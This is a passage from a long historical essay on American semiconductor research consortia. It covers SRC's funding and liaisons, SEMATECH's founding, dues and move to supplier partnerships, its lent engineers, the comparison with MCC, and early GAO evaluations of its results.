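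Even a well-staffed member can't assign a liaison to every project. At two to four projects per person, a company would need 125 to 250 liaisons to cover the roughly 500 projects in GrantForward's profile. Members therefore have to choose, and most are at best viewers of most projects.

SRC once had a membership category for small companies but dropped it because neither SRC nor the companies thought the benefits worth the cost. The small companies' research was too short-term and too narrow to fit the larger members' goals. SRC also suspected that firms in industries that spend a small share of sales on research would find it hard to commit to a consortium. The chip industry spent 17 percent of sales on research at the time, among the highest shares of any industry.

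### Members and money today

SRC originally admitted only American companies but later opened its shortest-term programme to foreign ones. The members that the journalist Mark LaPedus listed in 2026 include Samsung and SK Hynix from South Korea and TSMC and MediaTek from Taiwan, alongside AMD, IBM, Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments. GrantForward's profile reports more than 20 member companies and more than 100 universities, while Purdue University's 2022 announcement, *Purdue-SRC partner in pursuit of advanced microelectronics, semiconductor workforce*, reports more than 25 member companies.

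An affiliate called SRCco pays for the large university centers. It made $47.1 million in grants in 2024, down 21 percent from 2023, according to the tax filing summary in Grantable's *SRCCO*. SRC also funds smaller projects directly. Its yearly call was worth $16.5 million in 2023, according to SRC's *Semiconductor Research Corporation announces 2023 Call for Research, $16.5M in Funding Opportunities* (2023), and $13.8 million in 2024, when four of its research programmes issued no call. The first SPARC round in 2026 covered 21 projects and more than $13 million. One of its awards pays for five packaging projects over three years, according to Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026).

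If each call covers three years of work, three calls overlap at any time and SRC pays out roughly one call's worth a year. Adding the centers suggests that universities received a little over $60 million in 2024. SRC's budget was just over $15 million in 1984, and prices have roughly tripled since then, so real growth has been modest.

Part of this money comes from governments, and SRC also counts some money that it never handles. Three academics who published the main study of SRC in 2014 described three kinds of "leveraged" funding:

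- Directed funding comes from a sponsor outside the industry, which transfers the money to SRC to manage.
- With collaborative funding, an outside body, usually a government agency, invests jointly with SRC but pays the university itself.
- Influenced funding is money that an outside body spends on research relevant to SRC after hearing SRC's views.

SRC's arrangement with the National Science Foundation for the nanoelectronics initiative looks like collaborative funding. Each organization judged projects by its own criteria, and the two then agreed on which to fund together. Influenced funding is the hardest to credit to SRC, because the funding agency might have paid for similar work without SRC's advice.

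In 2007, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association put SRC's cumulative investment at nearly $1 billion, according to Chip History Center's *SRC 25th Anniversary*. Soon after SRC's thirtieth year, the trade publication Silicon Semiconductor put it at nearly $2 billion. SRC is very unlikely to have spent as much in those few years as in the previous twenty-five. The larger figure covers research that SRC supported together with government agencies, so it probably includes their money.

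Members pay a smaller share of the cost when research is further from use. SRC reported in 2011 that industry paid almost all the cost of research expected to matter within 3 to 5 years, 50 to 60 percent for research 5 to 10 years away, and 15 to 30 percent for anything further off. It expected companies to stay away if they had to pay more for the most distant work, and to lose interest if they paid nothing. The theory of spillovers would predict roughly this decline in industry's share, since a firm is less likely to keep the gains from research whose use is many years away.

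The government can also withdraw funding quickly. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded $285 million to an SRC-led group for an institute on digital twins, computer models that mirror real equipment. LaPedus reports that the Trump administration cancelled the project in 2025.

### How often results reach production

SRC wrote in 2011 that it had examined a number of commercial technologies that used results from its research, but it did not name them or say how many there were. It also reported that nearly 20 companies had started from SRC-funded research, and that many of these had turned the research into services that chip makers, including SRC members, were using. Start-ups that sell services back to members are thus the best-documented route into production, even without a named example. SRC had supported thousands of students, but its research led to less than one start-up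 a year over 29 years.

The true number of useful results is probably higher, because other routes are hard to trace. After 10 or 12 years a company may have changed the original idea a good deal, and the person who brought it in may have moved on. SRC itself warned that counts of papers, patents and students measure productivity, not necessarily progress towards a consortium's goals. At the annual reviews, the engineers can judge only whether the work still looks promising, because a project ends after about three years, long before most products could exist.

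Outsiders can check whether the nanoelectronics initiative has produced the CMOS replacement that the members wanted, and so far it hasn't. About twenty years after the workshops that shaped the initiative, almost all digital chips still use CMOS. SRC cautioned in 2011 that the ten or so devices left on the list might not yield the perfect one, though the research may have produced other useful things.

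### What the main study can support

For the 2014 study, three academics used SRC's documents and interviews, and their published list of interviewees has 19 people. They attributed SRC's durability to members who make the decisions and keep the research focused on applications, frequent contact between company engineers and university researchers, and flexible funding. They also stressed SRC's low overheads and the thousands of graduate students it had trained, and suggested that federal research programmes might copy some of these practices.

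Nine of the 19 interviewees worked for SRC, eight came from companies and two were professors. They know how SRC works, so the study is good evidence about its procedures. But most of them had reason to think well of it, and the researchers had no comparison group, such as companies that left or professors whose proposals SRC rejected. An abstract on Grantome, another grants database, describes a separate academic study of the nanoelectronics initiative. Its investigators acknowledged a similar limit because they had only one industry case.

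Companies can leave SRC, and enough have stayed to keep it going for more than forty years, which is some evidence that membership is worth the fees to them. But a company might renew for the recruits alone, without using any of the research, so renewals aren't enough to tell which of the channels works.

SRC's records could help to estimate how much liaisons contribute to moving university results into member firms. Its website lists the liaisons on each project, and SRC has suggested counting how often patents and papers by industry authors cite the research. Someone could compare later citations and hires between members that sent a liaison to a project and members that only followed it. Companies probably send liaisons to the projects they already care about, though, so the difference would overstate what the liaisons achieved.

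## 1987 to 1992: SEMATECH is founded and turns from shared processes to suppliers

SRC paid for university research that might take ten years to reach a factory. By the mid-1980s the chip companies also wanted help with the factories they were already running. In remarks published by the National Academies, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor with pushing the industry towards collective action. The companies examined their procedures and concluded that they were good at developing new devices but poor at manufacturing them.

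In September 1986 the Semiconductor Industry Association set up a task force to design a manufacturing consortium. Some early planners wanted it to make DRAMs for sale. The few American companies still selling DRAMs did not want another competitor, and IBM feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did, according to Reason's *DRAM Scam*, a hostile account from early 1992 by Brink Lindsey, a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade cases. The planners settled for research, and SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for sale.

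### The case for public money

In December 1985 a Defense Department official asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, how the American chip industry's decline would affect weapons. The Board's task force compared 25 chip products and manufacturing processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12, American companies ahead in 5 and the two level in 8, according to *Federal Research* (1989), the first in a series of reviews of SEMATECH by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In February 1987 the task force recommended a manufacturing institute, funded with $200 million a year of defence money for five years.

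Lindsey points out that the advisers included people from companies that then joined SEMATECH. He also argues that Japan dominated ordinary memory chips, while advanced weapons depended more on specialised logic chips, where American companies still led. The comparison of 25 technologies is therefore better evidence of a manufacturing problem than of a military one.

Before Congress decided whether to fund SEMATECH, the Senate Commerce Committee asked the Congressional Budget Office for an analysis. The resulting paper, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), also expected any military benefit to be slow and incidental, but found a better argument in spillovers. A study it cites found that the first company to sell a radically new chip kept its lead in market share about three times in four, while the first to sell a routine improvement, such as the 64K DRAM,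 kept its lead only about one time in three. Companies therefore had good reason to put their money into new designs and leave manufacturing to others. Device makers spent only 10 to 15 percent of their research money on manufacturing, or $200 to $300 million a year, and equipment suppliers spent another $500 million. The $250 million a year that SEMATECH's planners wanted would have raised the total by about a third.

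Webre also warned that rivals who met to plan research might collude or all bet on the wrong technology. A similar industry effort, Operation Leapfrog, had collapsed when business picked up in 1983 and 1984. Research results might also spread so slowly that members kept benefits taxpayers had helped pay for, or so fast that Japanese companies got them too. Webre thought SEMATECH would probably improve American manufacturing without restoring the market share of the 1970s.

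In December 1987 Congress authorised defence grants to SEMATECH, planned at $100 million a year for five years, half of what the Defense Science Board had suggested. The law capped public money at half the cost of the research. State and local money counted towards that limit, so the members planned to match the value of the site and buildings that the University of Texas had provided in Austin. By July 1989 the members had paid in about $143 million and the government about $142 million.

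### Members and dues

The companies incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987 as a non-profit. Its 14 members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity.

SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies. Flamm and Wang report that it rejected the Japanese company NEC's attempt to join in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States. The rule was awkward for a body that Congress had funded to help the American economy. It kept NEC from using the results in its American factory, while American members could use them in their factories abroad, as Webre had warned.

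Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, or of its chip purchases if it mainly made electronic equipment, with a minimum of $1 million a year. Flamm and Wang give the maximum as 15 percent of the private half of the budget, or $15 million. Webre, writing before the rules were final, describes the cap as 15 percent of total funding, which would have been more than twice as much. The table uses Flamm and Wang's figure.

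| Annual chip sales | 1 percent of sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | $15 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5% |

The cap on dues kept any one company from dominating the consortium, but the cap and the minimum together meant that the largest companies paid the smallest share of their sales. A company with $50 million in sales that spent 10 percent of its sales on research, and 15 percent of its research budget on manufacturing, would have a manufacturing research budget of $750,000, less than the minimum dues.

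Members committed themselves for four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. This limited the free riding that voluntary contributions invite.

### Who decided what SEMATECH did

Every member had a seat on the board, and so did SEMI/SEMATECH, a separate association of American equipment and materials suppliers. DARPA, which oversaw the grant for the Defense Department, sent a programme manager who could speak but not vote. An executive technical advisory board set broad priorities. Fourteen specialist boards, on subjects from lithography to yield, typically met four times a year to review the technical plans.

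The government funded SEMATECH through a grant. A defence contract would normally have fixed the work and milestones in advance, but the agreement with DARPA mainly required a new operating plan each year. Congress had also limited the Defense Department's power to change the programme. Congress created an advisory council of officials and business leaders to oversee SEMATECH, but almost two years later the council had not met because the department had not nominated the seven industry members.

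DARPA still had some influence. Before signing the agreement in May 1988, it insisted that SEMATECH set clearer milestones and spend at least 20 percent of its budget outside the consortium. That spring it told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose the money, according to the timeline in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011). Robert Noyce, who had helped to found SRC, took the job.

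People who have studied SEMATECH disagree about whether the government gave up too much control. William Spencer, who succeeded Noyce in 1990, wrote with Peter Grindley in 1993 that central management by experienced industry people gave SEMATECH the freedom to change its research agenda. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes them and goes further, arguing that fixed government targets would very likely have broken up the consortium. Benzmiller replies that the same freedom kept DARPA from pursuing the research it wanted for itself, and that the government got no tangible technology for its money. Both can be right, because a grant with few conditions suited an industry that was still working out what it needed but left the Defense Department with little claim on the result.

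### From a shared factory to the suppliers' machines

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house. It would build a model factory, develop better chipmaking methods there and pass them to its members. The work would have three phases, narrowing the lines on a chip from 0.8 micrometres to 0.5 and then to 0.35, by which time American companies were supposed to lead the world again.

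SEMATECH needed real chips to practise on, and only the members had them. AT&T lent the process for a fast memory chip, along with some partly finished wafers and engineers. IBM lent the process for its 4-megabit DRAM. In March 1989 the new factory finished its first chips using the AT&T process, three days early. But AT&T regarded the process as proprietary, so SEMATECH couldn't give the other members details of how its steps fitted together. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that the members would therefore gain nothing if SEMATECH improved the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer.

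Even without AT&T's restriction, a model factory would have had limited value. The chief operating officer said that making wafers from beginning to end duplicated what the members did in their own factories. T.J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress Semiconductor and a persistent critic, argued that a company learns to make chips cheaply by making and selling many of them, which SEMATECH could not do. Lindsey adds that other companies, including American ones outside SEMATECH, had been selling 0.8-micrometre chips since 1986.

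To get around the secrecy in its next phase, SEMATECH hired Hewlett-Packard in May 1989 to design test devices and planned to give every member the process data. By then, though, the state of American equipment suppliers was a more urgent problem for the members. An internal study early that year found that they expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that these suppliers would not survive the loss of business without a major effort to help them.

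The members feared that they would then depend on Japanese suppliers, who might serve Japanese chip makers first. It's hard to tell how serious this danger was. When SEMATECH accused Japanese suppliers in 1991 of holding back their best machines, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments all said they had never had trouble getting them.

SEMATECH rewrote its programme in 1989. It spent less on manufacturing methods, dropped testing and packaging, and gave up its plan to build a new clean room for each phase. By 1991 about 48 percent of the budget was going to outside research, mostly contracts with suppliers. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) says the consortium made the change because its original aims had proved hard to achieve.

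The consortium had moved from horizontal cooperation among chipmakers to vertical cooperation between chipmakers and their suppliers. AT&T and Motorola could now help a supplier build a better etching machine without having to show each other how they used it.

The mistake was expensive. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a July briefing for the Senate, reported that SEMATECH spent $990 million from 1988 to 1992, including $349 million on building and running its facilities. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a September review of the lessons learned, reported that SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of the factory's capacity. GAO thought that studying the suppliers properly at the start might have led to a cheaper factory for testing individual machines. SEMATECH's officials answered that this overlooked the need for flexibility, and cited the 1989 change as proof. GAO's argument seems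 stronger, since the suppliers had been losing market share for years before the factory opened.

### What a supplier project involved

SEMATECH ran two main kinds of project with suppliers. In a joint development project, it helped pay for a machine the industry would need for a future generation of chips. In an equipment improvement project, it helped make an existing machine more reliable or productive. By April 1992 it had announced 30 joint development contracts and 13 equipment improvement contracts.

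The members first agreed on what the machine had to do. SEMATECH then negotiated a contract, often sharing the cost with the supplier, and the supplier delivered a machine for testing. Most American suppliers had sales below $10 million a year and couldn't afford a clean room, so SEMATECH set aside about a third of its own, where engineers from the members and the supplier could work together. Before buying a machine, a factory has to "qualify" it by showing that it meets its specifications and keeps doing so. SEMATECH developed a common method for this, so a supplier didn't have to pass different tests for each customer.

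SEMATECH first planned to test each machine as part of a complete production line. It later tested machines individually and used computer models to simulate the rest of the line. CSIS reports that this was just as accurate and 25 percent faster, and that it removed much of the need for the model factory.

Some projects took place in the members' own factories. Rodgers found from court documents that Intel had received a free $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. According to Lindsey, the package came to 23 percent of Intel's dues for the year. That implies dues of just under $15 million, which fits Flamm and Wang's account of the cap. Rodgers called such arrangements kickbacks. Intel did work in return, and SEMATECH could not easily do its own testing on a real production line. But if the payments were worth more than the work, the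 members were paying less than half of the true cost.

The device makers also had to treat their suppliers differently. Previously a supplier might sell a machine and learn little about how it performed in use. In June 1990 the device makers approved guidelines for sharing their plans with important American suppliers and telling them how the suppliers' machines performed over time.

Members continued to cooperate with one another where it was safe. They submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and SEMATECH circulated the results so that each company could recognise only its own figures. One member found that it was paying more for electricity than any other and negotiated a lower rate. Some members also learned from talking to one another that they had been guarding much the same trade secrets.

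### The failure of GCA

SEMATECH put its largest effort into lithography, the printing of patterns on the wafer. It spent $145 million on this between 1988 and 1992, mostly with two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. GCA dominated the market for wafer steppers in 1980, but by 1991 Japanese companies held more than 80 percent of it.

In July 1992, GAO reported that both suppliers had released machines that closed the technical gap with Japan. Digital Equipment planned to use GCA's steppers in a new factory, and at least two other members had bought a more advanced model. But GCA closed soon afterwards. CSIS puts SEMATECH's investment in the company at $75 million and calls it perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

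The money seems to have produced a competitive machine but not enough customers. SEMATECH's contracts gave its members the right to buy new equipment early but did not oblige them to. A company that had already built its factories around Japanese steppers would have had to retrain people and requalify its processes to switch. Early sales were also a poor guide to demand, because SEMATECH had placed 14 GCA steppers, worth about $2 million each, in four members' factories. If the $75 million includes those machines, more than a third of it was spent on GCA's products.

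Critics at the time blamed SEMATECH's determination to save American companies in a global business. If it had only wanted good steppers for its members, it could have worked with Nikon or Canon. But it had promised Congress an American supply chain, which left it few firms to choose from and a lot to lose if one of them failed.

### The companies outside

SEMATECH's turn to suppliers created a new conflict with device makers that had not joined. In 1989 engineers from Cypress visited Westech, a maker of wafer-polishing equipment, and weren't allowed to see one of its machines. Rodgers learned why a year later, as an expert witness in a tax dispute between SEMATECH and the county around Austin. Westech had agreed to sell the machine only to SEMATECH's members for a year after its normal introduction.

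SEMATECH defended the rule by arguing that its members had paid for the technology and should get the first chance to use it. This argument has some merit, and the president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned GAO that others would free ride on SEMATECH unless its members got some specific advantage. But taxpayers had paid half, and Cypress was also an American company.

The rule also hurt the suppliers it was supposed to help. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991, and a supplier that had to turn away Japanese customers for a year would lose sales to Nikon or Canon and might never win them back. SEMATECH relaxed the clause in 1991. Members could now order and receive new equipment first, but the supplier could sell it to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors, as soon as it was ready. Members kept a small head start, and equipment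 developed partly with public money became more widely available.

Small companies also objected to the price of joining. GAO interviewed executives of ten device makers outside SEMATECH, including Cypress, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they couldn't afford the $1 million minimum. The ten companies had generally gained little or nothing from the research, although five executives thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. Four wanted information about the research or access to SEMATECH's workshops and papers. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would offer such benefits, but was unsure whether lower dues would attract many small firms.

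Lindsey's broader complaint is that SEMATECH subsidised large, established companies while newer ones, which competed on design, were leading the industry's recovery. Many of these firms owned no factories, so they would have had little use for a manufacturing consortium, whatever it charged.

### Three members leave

LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left SEMATECH in its first years. Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992, while Benzmiller's timeline lists three members resigning in 1990. The two-year notice period might explain the difference for some of them, but not for Micron. GAO said in July 1992 that Micron had only recently announced it would leave. By September, GAO listed LSI Logic and Micron as having withdrawn and Harris as still a member.

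Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. They had wanted SEMATECH to pursue its first strategy of improving manufacturing methods to raise yields and cut costs, and were less interested in helping suppliers develop the next generation of equipment. Micron was the only one of the 14 that did not answer GAO's questions, and GAO recorded no reason for its decision.

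## How SEMATECH's lent engineers carried results home

SEMATECH did most of its work in Austin and at suppliers' plants, away from its members' production lines. To get results back to the members, it relied mainly on assignees, employees whom the members temporarily lent to the consortium. CSIS reports that in the early years about 220 of SEMATECH's 650 to 700 staff were assignees, who typically stayed for 6 to 30 months.

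### From a vacancy in Austin to a job at home

To fill an assignment, a SEMATECH manager first wrote a job description. Once the finance office approved it, SEMATECH sent it to the member companies, which advertised the post internally or used screening panels to find candidates. One company considered seven applicants for each one it put forward, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). SEMATECH's managers, some of them assignees themselves, then interviewed the candidates and decided where each would fit.

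SEMATECH wanted people with 5 to 10 years of directly related experience who were in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field. The company that screened candidates seven to one also wanted people who had worked there for about five years, because by then they would know whom to talk to when they came back.

The member went on paying the engineer's salary and SEMATECH reimbursed it, so the member's main cost was losing a good engineer for two years. The number of people each member sent roughly followed its dues. At the end of September 1989 SEMATECH had 197 assignees, between 3 and 27 from each company. By March 1991 assignees held 212 of the 336 technical and management posts in its operating divisions, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Permanent employees mostly did jobs with little connection to technology transfer, such as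 finance and law. (SEMATECH's later project on 300mm wafers went further and filled about 90 percent of its technical posts with assignees, as Ham and colleagues report.)

Assignees ran projects, tested suppliers' machines and planned the factory. They also brought their companies' best practices, many of which SEMATECH adopted. One former assignee told interviewers that someone in the lithography programme also had to make sure members working on lithography got the information they needed. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) explained that members could also consult their own people in Austin about particular problems, so a company didn't have to wait two years to learn something.

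This put engineers from competing companies side by side, and some had been told to be careful. William Spencer, SEMATECH's second chief executive, recalled an engineer whose company had told her to listen, say nothing and lock her filing cabinet, according to the National Academies Press. *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) draws on interviews, observation and documents from SEMATECH to study how this changed. It describes early disorder, after which a "moral community" grew, in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate or specific return.

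SEMATECH also had rules to reassure the companies. It would not hire an assignee permanently unless the employer agreed, since a company that feared losing its best engineers would not send them. SEMATECH's general counsel told Semiconductor Digest that if an assignee invented something, the employer owned the patent and the other members got a royalty-free licence.

### Why a person could carry more than a report

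Companies that receive the same report can get very different amounts out of it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside knowledge, depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. A firm acquires much of that earlier knowledge by doing its own research. In a simplified form of their model, with absorptive capacity written as c, running from 0 to 1:

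usable knowledge = own research + c × (β × rivals' research + research from outside the industry)

Suppose a company does 50 units of research itself and belongs to a consortium that does 200 and shares everything, so that β is 1. Not counting research from other industries, the company ends up with 90 units of usable knowledge if c is 0.2 and 170 if c is 0.6, though it pays the same dues and receives the same reports in both cases.

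In the model, c also rises with the company's own research. If a member cuts its in-house research because the consortium is doing it, the member becomes less able to use what the consortium finds. This complicates the simple account in which joint research replaces the members' own. Cohen and Levinthal argue that spillovers can even encourage firms to do more research, because firms need their own research to learn from competitors.

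A firm's absorptive capacity also depends on how knowledge moves between its employees. Someone has to understand the outside work and know which colleague at home has a problem it could help solve. Cohen and Levinthal stress that much of this knowledge is specific to the firm, so a company can't easily get it by hiring an outsider. An assignee who had spent five years at Motorola and two at SEMATECH had both kinds of knowledge. The liaisons whom companies appointed to SRC's university projects did a similar job, but assignees worked at SEMATECH full-time.

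The executives in charge of the members' technical participation mostly agreed. In 1991 five of the seven whom GAO interviewed said that personal contact through assignees was the most effective way to transfer technology. One preferred workshops and seminars, and another preferred reports because they provided documentation. All seven companies had been sending assignees and had some interest in thinking the effort worthwhile, but they had little reason to favour one method over another.

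Documents worked well for some things. In November 1988 SEMATECH gave each member a complete set of drawings, specifications and construction records for its new factory, which it had built in 32 weeks instead of the usual two years. More than 200 people came to Austin for a three-day workshop. SEMATECH then sent out an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions, mostly about costs, equipment specifications and safety. Six members said they planned to copy the technology, and by 1991 two of the seven executives reported that their companies had used it in new factories.

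The members had 194 questions about the building, even though a building is easier to describe on paper than an etching process. A contractor can follow a drawing without having seen the architect try alternatives.

### Meetings, benchmarks and training for suppliers

Besides hosting assignees, SEMATECH received an average of five visitors a day from member companies in 1989. By the early 1990s it was holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing technology for engineers from the members, the federal laboratories and universities. Previously, manufacturing staff from different chip companies had no regular forum for comparing problems and agreeing on what to ask of their suppliers.

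Blind benchmarking, the anonymous comparison of factory performance, required the least trust. It showed lagging companies that they were behind, but a company that learned its machines were idle too often still had to find out why.

The Manufacturing Methods Council helped with the second part. It set up teams to study particular machines, find what was wrong and test solutions that every member could use. When one company found that pumps used most of a machine's power, a team worked out which pumps could idle and when, and the manufacturer adjusted the idling modes, which cut energy use substantially. The company lost very little by sharing this discovery, since customers didn't choose memory chips based on the pumps in the factory.

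Members also needed better machines, which meant changing how they dealt with suppliers. According to Benzmiller, Obi Oberai of IBM interviewed both sides and found that production managers wanted reliable machines, while purchasing managers, who controlled the money, wanted cheap ones. Suppliers compromised, and the factories got poor equipment. An assignee could report this to the production managers at home but could do little about the purchasing department.

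SEMATECH budgeted $10 million for a programme called Partnering for Total Quality, which taught device makers and toolmakers good manufacturing practice and cost management. Its guidelines drew on the criteria for the Malcolm Baldrige award, a US national prize for quality. Most members called the guidelines one of SEMATECH's most important initiatives, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

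In GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), executives from 21 of 31 suppliers said their relationships with American chip makers typically rested on short-term considerations. Two years later, 23 of 26 suppliers said relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since the guidelines. The two surveys asked different questions, and all the suppliers belonged to SEMATECH's sister association, but the share reporting improvement is large enough to take seriously.

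### Pet projects and weak budgets

CSIS reports that some assigned engineers promoted pet projects from their home companies that had little or nothing to do with SEMATECH's strategy. Most assignees also had little experience forecasting costs or managing a project budget, partly because SEMATECH had asked for outstanding engineers and their two-year terms gave them little time to learn administration.

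When SEMATECH was buying machines, a badly run project could waste millions. Benzmiller, citing Browning and Shetler's book *Sematech* (2000), says that in 1988 the chief operating officer, Paul Castrucci, began to authorise expensive equipment that was not necessarily in the budget. Some of SEMATECH's opponents in Congress thought it had gone on a spending spree, which Benzmiller says triggered a GAO audit. The best-documented case of weak budgeting therefore involved one of the consortium's most senior people, so it would be unfair to blame visiting engineers alone.

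SEMATECH responded by creating an investment council, which set up a consistent system for requesting bids, grading them and awarding contracts. Browning and Shetler say that its chief function was to legitimise and integrate spending procedures, not to decide where the money went. Managers had been competing to dominate the allocation of contracts, and the council gave them financial rules and strategic guidelines that everyone could see. Engineers could still propose pet projects but had to justify them under the same rules as everyone else.

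The council did not settle what counted as a result. Bill George, who joined SEMATECH in early 1991, told Browning and Shetler that when people there were asked about its output, they would say how many reports they had published, meetings they had held and documents they had sent to members. In 1990 management had started a "master deliverables list", which gave each project's objectives and milestones, such as the date a machine should arrive for testing. George's account suggests that the habit continued for a while after the list was introduced. In late 1990 the members used the list to judge 57 projects and found that 17 were between two and five and a half months late, including 10 that their own executives had given high priority.

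### Sending good people and getting them back

A member had a reason to send its second-best engineers. If it sent a star, its competitors would share in whatever the star achieved, and its own factory would lose that person for two years. If it sent someone it could easily spare, it would still get the reports and licences. This is free riding with people instead of money, and it is harder to police because talent can't be counted the way dues can. CSIS notes that giving up good engineers was particularly difficult for smaller firms.

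Noyce and then Spencer had to cajole the companies into sending talented people, and a weak engineer was likely to bring less home. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that the engineer's ability should matter a good deal, since a member that sent someone who couldn't follow the work would lose much of what it had paid for.

The evidence on the assignees' quality is favourable but weak. In 1989 GAO reviewed the files of 20 randomly chosen assignees. Ten had at least one "outstanding" rating from their interviews, six had none, and four files contained no evaluation. Five of the six without an "outstanding" rating had arrived in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was hiring quickly. In 1991 five of the seven executives rated the assignees' quality as high or very high. The other two rated only the people they had sent, and rated them high. SEMATECH had turned away only a handful of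 candidates, either because the companies screened well or because it needed the staff.

Getting assignees back to their companies was the other weak point. Of the first 41 to leave, 17 had been on short assignments or belonged to a start-up team in California that did not want to move to Texas. Twelve of the other 24 had finished their terms and gone back to their companies, and one had returned early for a better job there. Three had not fitted in. The remaining eight, a third of this small group, had retired or resigned from the companies that had lent them, so they did not bring back what they had learned.

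Later results were better, though GAO then interviewed only assignees who had returned to their companies. It spoke to 19 of the 79 who returned between June 1990 and May 1991, and almost all said they would do it again. Fourteen called the experience valuable or very valuable, and 13 said the same of its effect on their careers. The other six's less favorable views could also hurt SEMATECH, because its managers expected to attract good people only as long as engineers thought an assignment in Austin would help their careers.

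How easily assignees fitted in may have depended on their past experience. *Building on the Past* (Beyer and Hannah, 2002) followed two groups of experienced professionals through their first six months in a research organisation. Those with varied experience generally adjusted better, partly because they more easily found uses for what they already knew. SEMATECH preferred long, directly related experience, so some of its assignees may have been better engineers but had more trouble fitting in. The study covered only people's arrival, not their return to their home companies.

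An assignee could also come back too early. A company that had just finished a factory might not buy new machines until it built the next one, and by then the engineer who had tested them might have forgotten the details or moved to another job.

### MCC and its own researchers

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), SEMATECH's older neighbour in Austin, did long-term research on computer architecture, software, chip design tools and packaging. Its founders expected the member companies to supply most of the researchers. MCC's first head was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency. He thought many of the people the companies offered were not good enough, so he hired most of the scientists directly. The standard history of MCC is David Gibson and Everett Rogers's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* (1994).

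MCC got strong researchers this way, but Gibson and Rogers describe persistent trouble getting members to use the researchers' work. The researchers and the companies had different ideas of what a finished result was, and many researchers had no former colleagues inside the companies waiting for it. Members did post representatives to MCC, and its later heads moved towards shorter projects closer to what the companies wanted. Benzmiller reports a common view that MCC fell short of its backers' expectations, whereas SEMATECH made lasting contributions.

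At least six companies, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and National Semiconductor, belonged to both, so the contrast between the two consortia is unlikely to come only from one having more capable members. It fits the idea that a company absorbs research more easily when its own people have done some of it.

But SEMATECH and MCC also did different work. A method for testing an etching machine is useful within a year or two, while research on new kinds of computer may take ten years to reach a product, and much of it never will. MCC's members also paid for individual programmes and had rights mainly to the results of the ones they funded, which limited what they could take home regardless of who had done the research.

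MCC may have been short of assignees because companies did not care much about the research and so sent mediocre candidates. If so, they would probably have ignored the results even with more of their engineers on the staff. Two cases aren't enough to separate this explanation from the one about missing personal links.

SEMATECH's results could also reach members without an assignee, because members could buy the machines that suppliers had improved. One of the seven executives told GAO that his company had put virtually all the equipment from the improvement programme into use because it already owned and ran nearly all of those machines. MCC's software research had no such supplier to sell the results to members, so MCC relied more on people to transfer them than SEMATECH did, even though it had fewer people to do so.

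A member could value the assignee programme and still leave SEMATECH. LSI Logic's executive was among the seven who rated the programme "very effective" overall in the 1991 interviews, but the company left.

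## 1992 to 2003: What the evaluations of SEMATECH found

In 1992 Congress had to decide whether to keep paying half of SEMATECH's costs, but it had few measurements of how well the consortium worked. Auditors and economists later produced a handful of studies. Most examined whether members got their money's worth or whether joining changed how much they spent on research, because those things are easier to measure than the benefit to the country.

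### What the members told the auditors

For *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (July 1992), GAO asked the 14 original members what return they were getting on their dues. Six said they were breaking even or better overall. AT&T and Texas Instruments had reached that point only in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and Micron didn't reply. Digital Equipment, Intel and Rockwell gave examples of benefits but no overall answer.

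NCR said that it had brought new technology into its factories 9 to 12 months earlier because of SEMATECH. Members also liked SEMATECH's "cost of ownership" model, which counts a machine's running costs and the wafers it spoils as well as its price. According to the model, SEMATECH's improvements to one type of machine that deposits tungsten saved more than $2 million a year for each machine in full use. Improvements to a machine that etches tungsten saved $180,000.

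These answers are probably a fair guide to what the members liked, but they are weak evidence of what SEMATECH was worth. The companies made their own calculations, and they argued for more federal money in the same answers.

VLSI Research, the market research firm, credited SEMATECH with helping American factories catch up in yield. Its figures are in percent:

| Year | United States | Japan | Japanese lead (points) |
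|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
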